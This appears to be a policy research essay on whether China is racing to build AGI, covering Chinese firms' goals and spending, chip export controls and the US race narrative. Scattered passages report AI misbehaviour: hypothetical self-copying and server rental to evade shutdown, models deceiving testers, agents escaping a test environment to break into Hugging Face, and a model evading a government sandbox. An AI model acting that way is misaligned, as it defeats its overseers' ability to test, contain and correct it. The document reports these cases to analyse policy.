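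If a thorough search finds no trace of a secret Chinese AI programme, an analyst should become much less suspicious of a giant hidden data centre but only slightly less suspicious of a small laboratory. Suppose, using invented figures, that the analyst starts with a 10 percent suspicion that China has a large secret programme, and thinks such a programme would have a 30 percent chance of leaving no public trace. After the failed search, the suspicion should fall to about 3 percent. If the suspected programme were small and had a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, the same search should lower the suspicion only to about 9 percent.

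Beijing could also start a programme later by ordering companies to pool the chips they already own and stop serving some customers. Such a programme would need few new buildings, so outsiders might have only months of warning. Evidence that no programme exists today therefore gives limited assurance that none will start within a year.

People can also fear a hidden programme more than the evidence warrants. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy, describes how Americans who see China trailing on tests still worry that it has some secret advantage. No test result can settle that worry. CSET researchers warned that secrecy can contribute to such errors, and that a country unable to judge a rival's research openly will turn to spying, which makes the rival more secretive.

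According to ChinaTalk, it would suggest a change in China's aims if the government or major investors both radically concentrated resources and changed the tone of their public statements. The tone had hardened by September 2026, when Chen was writing of a battlefield. But the measures he proposed were still spread across chips, software, data and regulation, and those that Lianhe Zaobao listed did not include a central project to build AGI.

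## What Chinese AI companies aim at and can afford

Some Chinese companies state much bolder aims than the government does. Alibaba's chief executive has described a path to superintelligence, and DeepSeek told job applicants in June 2026 that AGI was near. But both companies have far less money and computing power than their American rivals, and much of the Chinese industry concentrates on applying existing AI.

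### The goals companies state

Alibaba, China's biggest online retailer and the owner of a large cloud-computing business, has made the boldest statement about superintelligence. On 24 September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech in Hangzhou called "The Path Toward ASI", which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) translates in full. Wu said that AGI now seemed inevitable and that AI would go on from there to superintelligence, which he described as intelligence that surpasses human cognition and can improve itself. According to ChinaTalk (2025), no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea before.

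Wu described three stages of AI. In the first, models learn from human writing. In the second, where he placed the AI of 2025, they use software tools to act on people's behalf. In the third, they surpass people, and he thought this would require direct access to data from the physical world. Carmakers, for example, usually plan next year's model from customer surveys, and he suggested that an AI with all the data from the vehicles themselves could design a far better car. He thought the models would also need to build their own training infrastructure and upgrade their own design, which amounts to recursive self-improvement. He gave no date for superintelligence.

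Wu also had a commercial interest in promoting superintelligence. He was speaking to software developers, many of whom rent computers from Alibaba, and superintelligence as he described it would require enormous numbers of computers. He predicted that only five or six giant cloud platforms worldwide could meet the demand. This forecast fits poorly with a belief in a decisive advantage, because it allows for several winners. He also said nothing in the speech about reaching superintelligence before the United States.

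DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable model, said in a recruitment notice of 25 June 2026 that "humanity is on the eve of AGI". It promised to at least double the size of every department and opened one post to people of any profession with "extraordinary abilities" who wanted to help create AGI (Liu, 2026, *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*).

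Recruitment notices are meant to make the work sound important, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a fuller account at a four-hour meeting with investors. Records of the meeting leaked in July 2026, although neither he nor the company had confirmed them at the time. In The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he says that the next model should above all be useful to DeepSeek itself, and that a model that speeds up the company's research would be the fastest route to AGI. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* lists the steps Liang expected after today's AI agents: continual learning (a model that goes on learning after its training ends), then a self-evolving "singularity", and eventually AI in physical bodies.

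Liang's remarks about timing sounded less certain than the recruitment notice. He said nobody had yet found a method of continual learning that really works. He expected AI to accelerate AI research gradually, without a critical point at which AGI suddenly arrives.

He also showed little sign of believing that the first company to reach AGI would dominate the rest. He thought the gaps between model companies came down to time and cost, and that none of the companies would make windfall profits. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he expected to keep DeepSeek's most advanced models open for anyone to download. He thought the company was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American ones and wanted to cut this to between three and six. Even if DeepSeek narrowed the gap that much, it could still reach AGI second.

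The Beijing start-up Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) also names AGI as its goal. Semafor reported in mid-2026 that Zhipu planned to fund its pursuit of AGI by listing its shares in mainland China. Yang Zhilin, the founder of the start-up Moonshot, described AGI as the company's goal in interviews in 2024. ByteDance, which created TikTok, has a research group called Seed whose stated purpose is to find new approaches to general intelligence.

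It is harder to tell whether Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, aims at AGI. It hired Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief scientist. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* describes a January 2026 summit on the development of AGI where he appeared with researchers from Zhipu and Alibaba. Tencent also invested 10 billion yuan in DeepSeek. The hire and the investment bring Tencent closer to AGI research, but they would make as much sense for a company that only wanted a better chatbot.

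These companies are not typical. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University, thinks most Chinese firms are working on applications. In his April 2026 testimony, Chan named DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies that talk about achieving AGI, but said the industry as a whole was more focused on making models more efficient, getting more people and businesses to use them, and building AI into physical products. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, published that March, calls these efforts races too, but they are ordinary competition by the definition used here.

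### What they spend and how they earn it

Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest American builders of data centres, planned to spend $650 billion that year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Tom's Hardware later put their plans at about $725 billion, an average of $181 billion each. Alibaba's capital spending from April to September 2026 was 118 billion yuan (about $18 billion), according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. At that pace, Alibaba would spend about $36 billion in a year, a fifth of the average for the four American companies.

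Capital budgets like these also pay for computers that serve customers, so Alibaba's accounts for July to September give a better idea of what it spends on its own AI models and apps. The division that contains its AI laboratory and Qwen apps had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and lost 10.5 billion, partly because of spending on AI capabilities and partly because the Qwen app was expensive to run. The cloud division had revenue of 61 billion yuan and an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion. Alibaba is therefore subsidising its AI research and apps heavily, but the subsidy is only about a fifth of its 50.5 billion yuan of capital spending that quarter, much of which serves paying customers.

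Wu also justifies the spending on commercial grounds, as one would expect from a cloud company. He has said that investments in AI computing should pay for themselves within three years, and he expects Alibaba's cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. Someone who thought superintelligence would decide everything would have less reason to care about a three-year payback. But Wu may believe in superintelligence and still have to answer to shareholders. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that the company's shares had fallen about 40 percent in 2026 and that it had a cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter.

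DeepSeek has much less to spend. Its first outside funding round, in mid-2026, raised a little over 50 billion yuan, about what Alibaba spends on infrastructure in one quarter. Liang put in 20 billion himself, and a national AI investment fund put in 1 billion, or 2 percent of the total (Sinocism, 2026). Liang told the meeting that the government "won't give me a single cent". That may be true if he meant grants rather than investment, but the state now owns a small part of a company that is trying to build AGI.

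DeepSeek's revenue had grown tenfold from 2025 but was still only $70 million by July 2026, according to a headline in The Information's *Deepseek*. Liang told investors that if technical progress stopped, the company could survive by selling access to its existing models.

Other start-ups already depend on such sales. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, says that Zhipu gets over 60 percent of its revenue from installing AI for businesses, and that MiniMax, another model developer, gets about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. The need for this revenue helps explain why firms that want AGI spend much of their time on applications. OpenAI also sells subscriptions because it needs revenue, so we can't reliably infer a company's ultimate aim from its customers.

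### Access to advanced chips

Chinese companies are limited by chips as well as money, because American export controls bar them from buying the best ones. According to Zhang's account of the leaked minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in mid-2026, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. American companies install hundreds of thousands of AI chips in their data centres. Liang said DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of its American rivals' computing power.

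Liang illustrated the difference with model size. He said the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses to produce each piece of text, while China's most advanced models had tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a similar estimate in January 2026. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports him as saying that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Liang was asking for money and Lin worked for a company deciding how much to invest, so both had a reason to stress the gap. But their estimates agree with each other and fit the difference in spending.

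Chinese companies get around the controls mainly by renting chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Some firms also seem to get restricted chips directly. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Chinese report from June that large technology companies were buying Nvidia's B300 chips without intermediaries. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. His post is weak evidence for something the companies would want to hide.

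On 16 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that officials will judge applications case by case and that the limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between buildings. The limit is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 4 percent of what DeepSeek had in the summer.

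Nvidia also said it was no longer shipping the H200, which Washington had earlier allowed it to sell to some Chinese buyers. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models. In September Alibaba announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, but in November Wu said the company might lower its long-term targets because of changes in chip policy around the world.

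Chinese chips may eventually fill the gap. Alibaba plans to start selling its new V900 processor in early 2027. Liang thought Huawei's latest large computing system was comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and that the main problem was Huawei making enough of its systems. If he is right, the shortage will last until Chinese factories can produce more.

### How far behind Chinese models are

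Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the lag at four to seven months, but only for cybersecurity tasks. Researchers usually measure such lags by counting the months between a leading model first reaching a given level on a set of tests and a follower reaching it.

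Other estimates vary more. The Cipher Brief article says America's lead over China has shrunk to two or three months, but gives no method. Liang's figure of 12 to 18 months, for DeepSeek alone, is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", despite the excitement about Chinese open models.

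Epoch's four months is how far open models lag behind the frontier. It is often treated as China's lag because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, but companies in other countries publish open models as well, and some Chinese companies keep their models closed. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, which has over 100 million daily users, runs on a closed model. If the best Chinese model at some moment is closed, China is closer to the frontier than its open models are.

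Unpublished American models have the opposite effect. Suppose that an American company finishes training a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in June. In October a Chinese company finishes and publishes an equally good open model. Comparing release dates gives a lag of four months, although the American company had the capability nine months before the Chinese company did. If another Chinese company had quietly finished an equally good closed model in August, the lag between the two countries' best models would be seven months.

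This may explain part of the difference between Epoch's estimate and Liang's, if he was allowing for models that American companies had not released. He may also have been thinking of the very large models that DeepSeek could not afford to train.

A company that is a few months behind may be much further from taking the lead. A follower knows the goal is achievable and can study the leader's products and published methods, while the leader has to pay for experiments that fail. A Chinese laboratory with a twentieth of the leader's computing power might therefore stay four months behind for years without ever being able to overtake.

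### Whether companies lack the chips or the desire

Chinese companies may spend less on frontier models because they have other goals, or because they cannot get the chips to do more. Brookings attributes the industry's other priorities to both its constraints and Beijing's policy. The distinction matters for judging China's aims because a company held back by export controls might race as soon as it could.

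There is good evidence that the shortage is real. Liang told investors that the differences with America in talent, models and applications could all be traced to computing power. Companies have rented chips abroad despite the trouble and expense, which they would be unlikely to do if they had enough. Within days of the new American rule, Wu spoke of cutting Alibaba's investment plans.

Liang's answers to investors suggest that the chip shortage is only part of the explanation. He said that research on continual learning, the work he considers most important, needs ideas and uses very few chips, so the shortage should not hold it back. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on another bottleneck, high-quality labelled data, and he thought that neither more money nor more chips would speed this up much. ChinaTalk's Skeptic described underused chips, which suggests that companies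 and local governments were distributing chips badly as well as running short.

Money would limit Chinese AI companies even if the United States lifted every export control. DeepSeek would still have only 50 billion yuan and modest revenue, and Alibaba's shareholders would still worry about its cash flow. Chips would probably be cheaper if they were plentiful, but only the richest companies, or those the state chose to support, could buy them on the American scale.

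What a company did with extra chips would reveal more about its aims. Suppose a company uses 15,000 chips to serve customers and 5,000 for research, then gets another 100,000. If the shortage had been holding back its ambitions at the frontier, it should put most of the new chips into research, including much larger training runs. If it mainly wanted customers, it might divide the new chips in the same proportion as before, or use an even larger share to serve customers, with lower prices and more services.

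Even in the second case, the company would have 30,000 chips for research, six times as many as before. More chips would bring Chinese companies closer to the frontier whether or not they cared much about AGI, so a shrinking lag would not by itself show that they had started to race. A rising share of chips going to research would be better evidence, as would a company limiting service to paying customers to free chips for a training run.

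DeepSeek would probably put its new chips into research. When most of its current chips arrived in mid-2026, it was already planning to expand every department and eventually build its own large computing clusters. Liang was also putting AGI ahead of profit. Alibaba is harder to predict, since Wu talks about superintelligence but most of the company's recent growth comes from renting out computers. For a firm like Zhipu, which relies on business contracts for revenue, much would depend on whether investors were willing to wait for returns.

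The November rule is the same test in reverse, because companies now have to decide what to give up. Wu expects Alibaba's cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 percent next year, down from 53 percent in the latest quarter, so its customers will bear some of the shortage. Lau expects delays to Tencent's training, which could mean that Tencent puts its customers first, or just that much of its training ran on the rented chips abroad that the rule affects.

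A long chip shortage can also change what companies want. Liang said American companies had never needed to keep costs down and so had not learned to do it as well as DeepSeek. A firm that has spent years making small models work and built a business on selling them cheaply may continue to do so after the shortage ends.

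## What Chinese officials say about losing control of AI

Warnings about losing control of AI are relevant to China's aims because nobody gains a decisive advantage from an AI they can't control. A government that thinks superintelligence could escape human control has a self-interested reason not to rush. It may still rush, perhaps because it expects a rival to build the system anyway. OpenAI, for example, is automating its research despite its own doubts about safety.

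Chinese officials have warned about loss of control since 2024, in increasingly direct language. They have not called for slower development.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most detailed official warnings come from the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's internet regulator oversees and updates every year. It is guidance rather than law. According to Reuters, the first edition, from September 2024, says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI will obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Such an AI might compete with humans for control. It could, for example, rent servers with stolen money and copy itself onto them, so that switching off its original computers would no longer stop it.

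In the September 2025 edition, the same dangers follow from a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. If AI improves steadily, a regulator can wait for early signs of trouble and then tighten the rules, but a sudden leap might leave no time for that. The edition names no cause for the leap, so it does not describe recursive self-improvement. It also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

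The regulator published the third edition on 14 September 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint, the edition describes AI as increasingly able to act on people's behalf, affect the physical world and deceive. Deception makes the other dangers harder to detect. For example, a developer learns little from testing whether a model tries to copy itself if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves well until the test ends.

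### Xi Jinping's remarks in July 2026

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. ChinaTalk concluded that he had put technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda.

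Xi's words could also be read more narrowly. He referred to risks that arise within AI itself as well as from its use, but a risk within AI could be an ordinary fault, such as a model that invents facts. "Human control" may also include the Party's control over what chatbots tell people, which his regulators already enforce. He then urged countries not to overstretch the idea of national security in AI, which the Journal's reporters took as a criticism of American chip controls.

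On 24 July, the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* published Zhong Yan's commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), whose title asks who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who runs out of the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary also explains that developers cannot make such a system safe by checking one action at a time, because hundreds or thousands of small steps can add up to a path that the designers never imagined.

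Zhong quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people will lose control of AI completely. Zhong also cited Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who says such fears project human behaviour onto machines, but concluded that more and more people see the risk as real. The commentary blamed America's reliance on the market and neglect of safety, and argued against refusing to develop AI. The following month, according to Reuters, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, so the problem is not limited to American AI.

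### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

A *Qiushi* article of 16 November 2026 warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, it describes how AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article does not call for slower development.

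Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, reports that the state security minister published a long essay in April in *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee. Officials read *Qiushi* to learn how the leadership wants them to think about an issue. An article in the journal carries more weight than a commentary on its website, but it does not bind the government as a plan or regulation would.

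In June, the same website carried a much calmer essay from another Party journal, *Red Flag Manuscripts*. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool with no consciousness or values of its own. He blamed panic about machines replacing people on ignorance of the technology, and warned that it could lead to strategic misjudgements. The contrast with November may reflect a change in Party opinion after the Hugging Face attack and the American warnings that followed, or only that different editors chose different writers.

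The November article appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, with AI on the agenda. The Party may have wanted to prepare its officials for an agreement, or to show the Americans that it took the danger seriously. Neither purpose would require China to change what it builds. If Xi or the Politburo started to use the phrase "intelligence explosion" themselves, that would be more telling.

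Ten days later, the senior security scholar Fu Xiaoqiang wrote about more familiar AI risks on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper. Fu heads a research institute linked to China's intelligence services. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he warned of deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms. He wanted faster legislation on AI, but also proposed a national AI system to detect threats. Hoje Macau's account does not mention AI escaping control.

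### Other priorities and the refusal to slow down

The foreign ministry dismissed American "fearmongering" on 14 September, the same day that the internet regulator published its warning about deceptive AI. The two positions are compatible, because a government can think AI is dangerous and still refuse a slowdown that a rival proposes. The authorities had also let the public read about the American warnings. Cowhig translates a *Global Times* report, carried by another state outlet on 10 September, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

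The slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed would also have hurt China. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wanted American companies to pace their work while Washington kept the democracies' lead "as large as possible". He also wanted to keep the export controls on chips. Beijing could hardly endorse a plan that included measures designed to hold China back.

Chen Yixin's September essay makes the government's priorities clearer. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that he put social stability first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention human extinction. She connects his fears with a major breach of WeChat that a Californian security company simulated that month. Much of daily life in China depends on the app, and an attacker who controlled it could steal private messages and spread false ones, so both of Chen's fears could come true without any AI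 escaping control.

Gao Wen, the laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first and that fear should not lead to restrictions on AI, according to *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* on the Russian news site Sia. But he made an exception for systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals. If Chinese regulators adopted that exception, it could cover some of the country's most ambitious research, since an AI that redesigns itself may well do both.

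Chinese state media also deny that the government will panic about AI later. On 23 November the *New York Times* published an opinion article predicting that China would do so and restrict its own AI companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, published in the Party-run newspaper *Global Times*, called this fiction and contrasted China's steady progress with an American debate over whether to slow AI "arbitrarily".

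The nearest thing to a call for caution in the state press came from Zeng Yi, a scientist who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. He discussed superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* in January 2026. The following month, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed English extracts under the words "Better slow than sorry". Zeng argued that safety should come first. The editors noted that his views were not necessarily theirs, but gave them a prominent place.

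### What Chinese researchers say about existential risk

Zeng is unusually direct. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, he said there had always been a risk that AI would replace humans and cause their extinction, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article by Zeng's colleague Huang, later of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that surpasses the human brain. Logogram also says Huang has long been interested in safety, so his interest can't be a response to the American warnings of 2026.

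Engineers at the leading Chinese laboratories sound less worried. Some told the Journal that an existential threat was at most a distant concern because the technology was too immature. Zilan Qian suggested to the Journal that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because they work with more advanced systems. She added that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of studying how their work affects society.

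The leaders of these laboratories have also tended to discuss other subjects. When several of them met at the AGI summit in January 2026, the highlights ChinaTalk chose for *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) concerned competition with America, business models and computing power. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that China needed more researchers willing to take risks on unproven ideas. The published translation covers only half of the conversation, so the leaders may have said more about safety in the other half.

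By late 2026 some Chinese companies were openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. The start-up Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That would explain why they worry so little, since researchers who expect self-improvement to produce a better programmer have less to fear than those who expect a system that nobody can switch off.

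In July, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself. He also promised what he called "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research on how AI systems reach their decisions, which would be an enormous commitment for a Chinese start-up.

### Whether the warnings are sincere or costless

A sceptic could say that Beijing gives up little by issuing official warnings, because Chinese companies trail the frontier and cannot yet build the systems the warnings describe. The warnings also let China present itself as the responsible power and blame America for the danger, as Zhong's commentary did.

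The pursuit of diplomatic advantage does not fully explain these warnings. The regulator put its warnings into guidance for China's own AI industry, two years before the American alarm of September 2026, whereas officials who wanted only a diplomatic advantage would have addressed mainly foreigners. Beijing also rejected the idea of an American slowdown, which a government that cared only about catching up would have had reason to welcome, at least if it could avoid slowing down itself. It may have done so because it expected Washington to demand the same of China.

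Most plausibly, many officials believe the danger is real but, like the engineers, think it is distant, and they want to catch up first. If so, their warnings are sincere but would do little to restrain China now. They could matter more once a Chinese company had a model that might cause the harm the drafters describe.

In May 2026 China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside data poisoning and software flaws. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These precautions do not show whether officials fear losing control of AI, because a government that cared only about fraud and hackers would want nearly all of them. Developers may also hire outsiders to assess safety, but China has not proposed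 placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

Officials' motives can be hard to infer even from a rule that would hurt Chinese companies. In July 2026, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would mean fewer customers for Chinese companies. The regulators may fear what the models might do, since nobody can recall a model that strangers have downloaded, but they could equally want to deny rivals an advantage.

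A rule that slowed Chinese developers and was useful mainly against loss of control would be better evidence that officials take that risk seriously. The licences that delayed Baidu's chatbot would not stop a laboratory from using an unreleased model to design its successor. Regulators who took the risk seriously would test whether such a model could copy itself or deceive its testers before the laboratory used it for research, and they would have the power to stop the work. They could also require companies to set aside a fixed share of computing power for safety research and let outsiders verify it.

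Zhipu may provide an early test of the warnings. If its self-training model hid its abilities from testers and the regulator halted the project while American companies continued theirs, China would clearly have given something up to act on the warnings. If Zhipu went ahead with self-improvement but never spent the promised billions on safety, that would support the sceptics, at least about the company. The government also has a chance to write stricter duties into law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

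## How Americans came to believe in a race with China

Americans talked about an AI race with China for several years before they connected it with superintelligence. At first they meant a contest to lead in a broad and useful technology. In the early 2020s, people in Washington began to think that the race would end when one country built AGI, and that this country would stay ahead for good. The racing belief is this later view combined with the claim that China is trying to build AGI first.

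### The 2017 plan and the first talk of a race

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing to China emerged in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and CSIS, a Washington think tank, responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". They thought the contest mattered at least as much as the space race.

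That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats his remark as typical of the growing talk of an "arms race". The review also quotes a milder aim from the Chinese plan, "creating a safer, more comfortable and convenient society".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later argued with Loke that China was not racing, was already worried about this language. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assessed the dangers of talking about a race and of actually having one, and looked for other ways to describe AI development.

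Technology executives soon used the idea of a race to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government, but now he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind competitors working under different rules. His argument depended only on Chinese companies selling similar products under looser rules, not on China wanting AGI.

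According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, companies and their allies in national security then used the argument to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to ask for state support. The institute says the argument went from an occasional talking point to a settled position, which joint bodies of government, military and industry repeated.

### How AGI became the finish line

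In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was underprepared. It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

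Some of the people behind the controls had come to the subject because they worried about AI itself. Transformer cites a WIRED investigation that traced the key work to a few people who had overlapped at Georgetown's CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had previously researched existential risk at Oxford.

ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, and three ideas then became popular in Washington policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who accepted all three had to care about a lead of even a few months. These ideas gave people a strong reason to fear a Chinese AGI project, but they were not evidence that China wanted one or had one.

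The fear reached President Biden's senior officials. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with them "came back to China", and that they had calculated every move to stop China from beating the United States in AI. We can't tell from interviews like these how many people in government agreed, or how many of them were thinking of AGI rather than AI in general.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" is probably the best-known public statement of the belief in a race with China. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity to beat China. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". He was predicting that the Communist Party would recognize the importance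 of AGI, which could turn out to be right even if nobody in Beijing was racing in 2024. A reader who remembers only his conclusion could easily think he had said China was already racing.

The same year, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then accept liberal democracy in return for a share of the economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI.

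### Scale AI's advertisement and the DeepSeek shock

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*. It read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code at the bottom linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on inauguration day. Commentators compared the shock to that of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes the comparison as a sign of how far perceptions of Chinese AI had shifted in just two years. Mint's opinion article *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* questions the parallel, partly because the United States controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about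 15 percent.

The comparison also blurs the difference between a state and a company. The Soviet government built Sputnik, whereas DeepSeek was a private firm that took no outside funding until 2026. R1 was good evidence of what a Chinese laboratory could do with limited means, and it made a close contest easier to imagine, but it revealed almost nothing about what the Chinese leadership wanted.

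Biden's officials had used the idea of a race with China to justify export controls on chips. Trump's officials kept the idea but used it to justify removing rules on American companies. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that when Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, supporters ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

### What Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction

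"The Most Dangerous Fiction" (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, is the fullest criticism of the belief in a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He observes that almost all the promotion of the stronger versions of the race story comes from the West, and that these versions do not match how China frames or develops AI in important respects. He concludes that the story of a race between the two countries for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

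He thinks the race to AGI is mostly among American companies. He and Loke made the same point in The Wire China, writing that these companies use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as a justification. OpenAI, for example, had warned that without access to copyrighted data "America loses".

Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global advantage, which is the main premise of people who want to race. He also accepts that rivalry over AI is inevitable for now. But he rejects the claim that China is already acting on that premise, though by writing "to date" he allows that the fiction could come true.

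He also noticed that people who do not believe in a race to superintelligence may support the same policies as people who do. An official who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still want the country to stay ahead in an important technology during a tense period, and could vote for the same data-centre subsidy as someone who expects AGI in two years. Support for such measures is therefore poor evidence of how many people in Washington believe in the race.

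His case is stronger about the Chinese government than about companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which now speak openly of superintelligence or AGI. But neither company has spoken of reaching it before the Americans, which supports his claim that talk of a race is mainly Western.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. Beijing's push to match Claude Mythos is some evidence for the second, at least in cyber capabilities. Critics writing in Lawfare object to the race metaphor because military AI has no fixed end point. They add that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up trailing competitors.

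### Who promoted the belief and what they wanted

"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces the history of how the technology industry promoted the story of a race with China to seek policies ranging from export controls to military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the co-authors based much of the Transformer article on this research. The table includes some of its examples and one from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI's argument about copyright.

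| Promoter | What they sought | What they stood to gain |
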